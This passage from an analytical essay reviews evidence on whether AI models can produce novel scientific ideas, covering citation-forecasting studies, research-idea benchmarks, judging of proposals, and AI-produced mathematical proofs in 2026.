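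However, a pair can't collect citations unless somebody links it, and most pairs stay unlinked. When Gu and Krenn tried to separate linked pairs with at least 100 citations from linked pairs with five or fewer, the AUC fell to about 0.67. Most of the network's apparent accuracy in predicting impact therefore came from predicting which pairs people would study. When they ranked about 694 million unlinked pairs using data up to January 2023, the top pair was "renewable energy" and "cancer cell", which they call a very high-risk bet.

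In *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (2026), Gu and Krenn used a language model to turn pairs of concepts into research proposals. Then 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society rated each proposal's interest from 1 to 5. Proposals from pairs with high predicted citations averaged 2.35, and those from random pairs averaged 2.45. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the citation forecasts helped identify interesting proposals. Pairs containing highly cited concepts tended to have higher predicted impact but lower ratings.

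The forecasts may still be useful. The language model may have been able to build a reasonable proposal around almost any pair, which would hide differences between the pairs. The ratings also don't measure value directly, because an interesting proposal can fail when somebody tries it.

### Why surprising papers have more impact

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, found that a model can predict new combinations very well and still give the lowest probabilities to the papers with the most impact. They studied 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. For each paper, they looked separately at its subject terms and the journals it cites. For each patent, they used its detailed technology codes and the broad classes of the patents it cites.

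Their model assumes that scientists combine things that are close together and already popular. It gives each term a set of probabilities, θ, for belonging to different hidden topics, and a number r for its popularity. The expected number of papers with a given combination is

λ = (sum over topics of the product of the terms' θ) × (product of the terms' r)

Suppose there are two topics. Term A has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, term B has 0.8 and 0.2, and term C has 0.1 and 0.9. For A and B, the first part of the formula is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. For A and C, it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If all three terms are equally popular, the model predicts that A will appear with B about four times as often as with C. If C is four times as popular as B, the two combinations are almost equally likely.

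Shi and Evans fitted the model to data up to each year and tested it on the next. They repeatedly compared the λ of a real combination from the next year with that of a random combination of the same size. For subject terms and codes, the real combination had the higher λ in 98 per cent of cases in biomedicine, 97 per cent in physics and 95 per cent for patents. For cited journals and classes, the figures were 99, 88 and 83 per cent.

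They then called a paper a hit if it was among the most-cited 10 per cent from its year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising subject terms were twice as likely as average to be hits, and those with the most surprising journals were four times as likely. Almost half of the papers that were most surprising in both ways were hits. One of these hits, a 1985 paper on dyes that glow when they bind to calcium, has more than 16,000 citations. The most surprising patents were twice as likely as average to be hits.

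The successful forecasts are compatible with the success of surprising papers because the two findings come from different comparisons. The forecasting test compares real combinations with random ones, and a random set of medical terms usually makes no sense. A model can pass this test without being able to list next year's papers, as Shi and Evans acknowledge. The comparison of hits includes only published papers, as in Uzzi and colleagues' study. The invented numbers in this table show how much that restriction matters.

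| Kind of combination | Possible | Published | Hits | Hits among published | Hits among possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| Surprising | 1,000,000 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 1 in 200,000 |

In this example, a surprising paper is five times as likely to be a hit as an expected one, but someone who picked surprising combinations at random would almost never succeed.

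The success of surprising papers is still a problem for any system that proposes whatever past patterns make most likely, because such a system would rank many of the most influential papers near the bottom. It wouldn't necessarily miss most of them, though. Shi and Evans sorted papers into 30 equal groups by how surprising they were. If the group with the most surprising journals has four times the average hit rate, it contains 4/30, or about 13 per cent, of all hits.

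Prizes show a different pattern from citations. Nobel Prize-winning papers in medicine combined subject terms in unusually surprising ways, but the combinations of journals they cited were less surprising than average. Shi and Evans suggest that disciplines give prizes mainly for advances on their own problems and undervalue work that crosses into other fields. If they are right, a model trained to imitate prize committees would learn to favor different combinations than a model trained on citations.

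Shi and Evans also looked at where surprising papers come from. Of the background factors they studied, publishing for an audience in a distant field best predicted a hit, ahead of having a team with varied backgrounds. To produce such work, a model trained on many fields would still need to recognise which methods from one field could solve a problem in another.

### Searching for improbable combinations

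One reply is that if a model can estimate which combinations are likely, people can also tell it to look for unlikely ones. Krenn and Zeilinger accept that forecasting trends can't produce surprising ideas by itself, since predictable ideas wouldn't be surprising. So they also searched for pairs of concepts with unusual positions in their network.

Sourati and Evans tested this reply more directly. They scored each material for plausibility, using Word2vec, and for distance from the researchers who study the property, counted in steps through shared authors. A setting called β, from −1 to 1, sets how the program combines the two scores. At 0, only plausibility counts. Negative values favour materials close to the researchers, and positive values favour distant ones. At −1 and 1, only distance counts.

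As β rose above 0, scientists later discovered far fewer of the predicted combinations and usually took longer to discover them. By the end of the study, they had confirmed none of the COVID-19 predictions made with β above 0.4. Sourati and Evans therefore couldn't use later papers to judge whether these predictions were good, so they used scores based on scientific theory or laboratory data. For thermoelectrics, they used calculated power factors. For diseases, they measured how closely a drug's protein targets were connected to the proteins involved in the disease. Such scores were available for about 45 per cent of the properties.

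By these measures, the quality of the predictions stayed high until β was nearly 0.4, although scientists no longer discovered most of them at values well below that. In the cases examined, the average score rose above that of published discoveries before falling. The most reliable range for β was 0.2 to 0.3.

This is the strongest evidence here that a program can find good combinations outside the areas where scientists are working, because it doesn't rely on scientists' later choices as proof of value. But the scores are estimates, and in the Word2vec study calculated power factors agreed only loosely with laboratory measurements. The program also did best when it still gave plausibility a large weight, and quality fell sharply when it looked only for distant materials.

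The method is also easiest to check where a theory can estimate how well a combination will work. No theory could do this for the copper oxide that superconducts at 93 kelvin, so if a program had suggested it, researchers would still have had to test it in a laboratory.

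## Whether models trained on existing knowledge can produce new combinations of it

The programs that forecast new combinations started from lists of materials or concepts and only had to rank them. A language model also has to come up with the combination and write it down. Sceptics doubt that it can do this for combinations that were not in its training data.

### Common components in a pair that never occurs

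Suppose someone had trained a model on a million medical papers published before Swanson proposed that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's syndrome. The numbers in this table are hypothetical. The chance column shows how many papers would mention both topics if the topics were unrelated. For the last row, that is 2,000 × 3,000/1,000,000 = 6.

| Pair of topics | Papers on the first | Papers on the second | Papers on both by chance | Actual papers on both |
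|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raynaud's and blood viscosity | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 60 |
| Fish oil and blood viscosity | 3,000 | 5,000 | 15 | 45 |
| Raynaud's and fish oil | 2,000 | 3,000 | 6 | 0 |

Three topics can each be common in a model's training data even if two of them never appear together, in which case that pair lies outside the training distribution. A discovery can therefore consist entirely of known components and still be unlike anything in the training data. Even if every discovery were a recombination, it wouldn't follow that models could produce them.

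A model could still produce the pair despite the zero in the table. A model that only reproduced the observed frequencies would never pair fish oil with Raynaud's. One that treated the topics as independent would predict six such papers in a million. One that had learned that both topics are connected with blood viscosity would predict more. Shi and Evans's model works in this third way, because it gives terms with similar hidden topics a higher chance of appearing together.

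Whether a neural network can combine familiar words in new ways depends on its training. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The training data included many combined commands for other verbs but only the bare command "jump". The networks got about 1 per cent of the combined commands with "jump" right. In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a network on many small tasks in which the meanings of the words kept changing, so memorising whole commands did not help. It got over 99 per cent of the combined commands right, but failed when a command needed a longer sequence of actions than any in its training data.

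Maya Okawa and her co-authors found something similar in 2023 with image-generating programs. They left some combinations of shape, colour and size out of the training data, and the programs eventually learned to draw them. The ability appeared quite suddenly, probably because a picture is right only if every feature is right. A program that gets each of three features right half the time gets all three right about 12 per cent of the time, but one that gets each right 90 per cent of the time gets all three right 73 per cent of the time. Combinations of rarer components took much longer to learn.

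So networks can produce combinations they have never seen, most easily when they know each component well and their training has rewarded combining. But this evidence comes from toy problems with a few components and an obvious right answer.

A model that can produce a good combination may do so very rarely. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of proposing the fish oil idea each time someone asks about Raynaud's, 10,000 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of getting it at least once. With 30,000 attempts the chance rises to 95 per cent, but someone would then have to find the idea among 30,000 proposals.

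### Finding connections and carrying them out

*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can recognise which earlier work would help answer a research question. It used 1,386 papers from 12 disciplines, all published in 2024 so that the models were unlikely to have learned from them. A program extracted each paper's question, background, hypothesis and "inspirations", meaning the earlier works that the hypothesis drew on. For example, the inspiration for backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, would be the chain rule from calculus.

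Each question gave a model the titles and abstracts of 75 papers, two or three of which were true inspirations. The others were a mix of closely related papers, papers from the same discipline and papers from unrelated ones. The model picked three papers from each group of 15, then picked three from the 15 it had kept. The table shows the share of true inspirations that the model kept. The Llama models have about 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

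| Model | Still there when 15 papers remained | Still there when 3 remained |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 81% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 46% |

GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models, did more than ten times as well as chance in the final round. Its success rate ranged from 35 per cent in physics to 75 per cent in energy science. These models are old by now, so current models can probably do at least as well.

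But choosing from 75 papers is much easier than searching a whole literature. Someone who kept the best 4 per cent of a million papers would still have 40,000 to read. The models also tended to select papers close to the question. In the first round, GPT-4o kept 55 per cent of the closely related wrong papers but only 2 per cent of those from unrelated disciplines. This tendency probably helped it here, because the true inspirations came from the papers' own reference lists, but it would be less useful for finding a connection as remote as Swanson's.

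Liu and colleagues assume that most hypotheses combine some background with a few inspirations. Their program searches each paper for inspirations until they cover the whole hypothesis, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate how many hypotheses are recombinations. The benchmark also leaves out the results of testing each hypothesis.

Models in Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeBench*, had to write working programs. In 1,308 of the problems, the solution combines code from different areas, such as data processing and graph algorithms. Another 551 problems test what the psychologist Margaret Boden calls exploratory creativity. These start from an ordinary problem and forbid the technique that a model used to solve it, then forbid the technique in the next solution, and so on. The score is

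creativity = quality × novelty

where quality is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. Novelty runs from 0 to 3 and measures how much the program differs from the code it combines, or from the solution without the restrictions. A working program with a novelty of 0.8 scores 0.8, while a stranger one that fails its tests scores nothing.

Larger models were much better at combining but only slightly better at exploring. Their programs worked more often but differed less from familiar ones. Giving models time to reason helped them explore more than it helped them combine. These results fit the view that recombination benefits mainly from broad knowledge, which larger models have more of.

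However, the problems already implied which things to combine, because another model, GPT-4.1, had made each combination first and then written a problem to match it. The results are good evidence that models can carry out a new combination, but not that they would have thought of it.

Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this with CREATE, a set of 931 questions that each require as many connections as possible between two things. One question is how the racing driver Sebastian Vettel is connected to someone who has been a partner of Kelly Piquet. A possible answer goes through Max Verstappen, who once drove for the same team as Vettel. Other questions are about genes or chemical compounds.

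A connection counts as strong if few other things share it. The actor Dakota Johnson's connection to Antonio Banderas, her former stepfather, is stronger than her connection to her many co-stars. A chain of connections is as strong as its weakest connection, and each extra chain adds fewer points the more it resembles one already given. For example, if two chains each have a strength of 4 and the distance between them is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the second adds about 1 point to the first one's 4.

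The most advanced models scored highest, but no single model found all the strong connections. More reasoning didn't always help, and telling models to be creative helped only a little. The task has the same form as the search that led Swanson from Raynaud's to fish oil. But every link is a fact already on record, and a strong connection doesn't have to be useful.

### Comparing research ideas and carrying them out

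In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had more than a hundred researchers write or review ideas for studies of language models. The reviewers didn't know which ideas came from an AI. They gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.8.

The three then had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out ideas assigned at random. When reviewers judged the finished projects, scores fell much further for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, and the AI's ideas lost their lead. Apparently, a proposal can seem original partly because nobody has yet run into its problems. These experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is more than two years old, so they are more useful as a warning about judging ideas on paper than as a measure of current models.

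*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested newer models on a larger scale. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas using only literature available in 2025. The study compared these proposals with papers that researchers published in those areas in 2026. As a group, the proposals drew on as wide a range of literature as the papers did, and included the tasks and methods that researchers went on to use. But they rarely proposed the same concrete approaches.

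A proposal can match later papers without being right, as with the forecasts of what scientists will study, so experts also reviewed AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals trailed the papers most on expected chance of success. Those whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests that most of them were weak ideas rather than missed opportunities. The comparison somewhat favors the human papers, because researchers usually publish only the projects that worked. It still counts against the hope that a model's most unusual proposals are its most valuable.

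Models do much better when they can test their ideas and try again. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, out of a language model. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, measured the result and tried to improve on it. The agents' best methods worked better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used.

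The agents may have won by testing more ideas rather than having better ones. But giving them the researchers' ideas as a starting point didn't improve their results, so a lack of good ideas doesn't seem to have limited them.

The evidence is mixed on which part of research is hardest for models. *TasteVal* (2026) found that the best model designed machine-learning experiments better than human experts. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *IdeaTaste*, the models found suitable directions but struggled with the concrete approach. One reason for the difference may be that *IdeaTaste* scores a proposal by its similarity to later work, so an excellent design that nobody used counts as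 a miss. This scoring method can't explain why the experts also expected the proposals to fail more often.

### Judging proposals without a test

If models produce thousands of ideas and most are expensive to test, a person or a model has to judge them without testing them. Gwern's daydreaming procedure uses a second model for this, so it works only if models are good at judging ideas.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. The researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose judges were confident. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77 per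 cent of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing would average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/92), or about 5 percentage points, so even the best score was slightly less than two standard deviations above chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best at other tasks, scored near chance. The ability to judge proposals evidently doesn't improve automatically as models get better at other things.

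Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, getting 69 per cent right. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. That could be correctable, and the researchers think future models could close the gap with people.

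It's also unclear how good the human judgments are. Before the discussions, researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time, and nobody carried out the proposals to see who was right. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the judges had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had also done little reasoning and couldn't search the web. So the test may underestimate both the judges and the model. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a model can reliably pick out its own best proposals in a field where they can't be tested quickly.

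### Mathematics in 2026

A program can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, so judging it doesn't depend on a critic's taste. Proofs also don't require new observations. This makes mathematics the best test of how far a model can get using only existing knowledge.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of the problems are fully solved and another 27 per cent are solved in special cases. A computer has checked a complete proof for 42 per cent of the problems. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models.

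djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. This is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

These results have made much recent commentary out of date. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) still described answers to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as AI's greatest successes in mathematics. An earlier Epoch AI interview, *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, included a discussion of whether AI could ever solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Patel's question about why models had made no discoveries no longer applies, at least in mathematics.

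### Old techniques and new ones in the proofs

Some of the proofs clearly recombine known techniques. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick, which replaces a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he reports finding this trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick was already known but had not been used on those problems before, and Sauer calls the solutions deeply creative.

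Other proofs are harder to classify. One of OpenAI's papers partly solved the Riemann hypothesis a few weeks before the full proof. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a strip where a quantity called the real part is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has one below 1/8, so the proof ruled out a quarter of the strip. Until then, mathematicians had ruled out only a sliver that narrows farther along the strip.

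Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which sounds like recombination. But it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers by filtering out those with unwanted factors. They quote one reader who found "nothing much" original in the paper, and the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said that nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without proving the whole hypothesis. Both can be right, because a proof that uses mostly familiar techniques can still reach an unexpected result.

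The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions seems to go further. The problem asks for an algorithm that can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, or a proof that none exists. It had stayed open because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions, and the AI model found a proof that doesn't need such a definition. That proof relies on two other new results from the same release. So the AI model was producing components for its own later proofs, and in Jones's model of recipes, this would keep the number of ingredients growing.

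Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21 per cent, are counterexamples, so most of the proofs are not lucky finds of a single exception. djbinder found a similar share among AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, and about a quarter among human results over the past decade.

These accounts cover only a few proofs, and mathematicians have yet to digest many of the others. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers, but he doesn't say how many are new techniques and how many are new uses of old ones. Any count would also depend on how finely techniques are divided into components. The new sieve is an origination if each sieve is a separate component, but a refinement if "sieve methods" is one component.

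How these results are classified matters less to the argument about AI than it does in other fields, because a model reached all of them without any new observation of nature. If some are originations, that weakens Masley's doubt that a model could invent a concept its training data didn't hint at. The results are a poorer test of Zahavy's claim that language models can't invent the premises of a new theory, because a mathematician who poses a problem also fixes the premises.

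### From proofs to measurements

Some of this ability will probably carry over to other sciences. Applying ergodic theory to a distant problem is the same kind of step as Laue's proposal to shine X-rays through a crystal, which also relied on published ideas.

But a wrong proof costs very little. OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, so roughly ten attempts failed for each one that succeeded, and the failures wasted only computing time. If each attempt had also needed a $100,000 measurement, which is what determining a protein's structure can cost, the 4,000 attempts would have cost $400 million, or about $1.1 million per success, and far fewer organisations could have afforded them.

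Automatic checking also helps during training. Developers train current models on human writing, but they also have them attempt problems and reward the attempts that a program can confirm, so a model can learn from proofs and programs that no person ever wrote. A laboratory can supply the same kind of feedback, but only as fast as it can run experiments.

A model working on a conjecture also has all the information it needs, because the conjecture either follows from the axioms or doesn't. A model working in an experimental science lacks this advantage, because the field's record leaves out much laboratory craft and any phenomenon not yet observed. Antonio Auffinger, a mathematician who has spent much of the past decade talking to biologists and other scientists, writes in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that the intuition behind a new experiment feels like witchcraft to him. He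 suspects that the way mathematicians find connections seems just as magical to biologists. If these are different skills, a model's success at one is weak evidence that it will succeed at the other.

Mathematicians had also chosen the problems. In Proofs and Prompts, Henry Wilton describes open problems as a resource that mathematicians have built up over decades or even centuries, and Nicholas Williams points out that part of their work is deciding what the good conjectures should be. A famous conjecture comes with a precise statement and good reason to think that an answer would be valuable. Röntgen had neither when his screen began to glow. Hall and Myers found that models mostly failed to pick better questions than a leading researcher, so success with ready-made questions may overstate what models could do alone.

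However, how quickly and easily an idea can be tested may matter more than whether it belongs to mathematics. Machine learning is an experimental subject, and Chen and colleagues' agents could not have predicted from theory how well a training method would work. They had to measure it, and they still beat experienced researchers. But each of their trials took about half an hour and a benchmark supplied the score, whereas an allergy drug has to go through years of trials in people.
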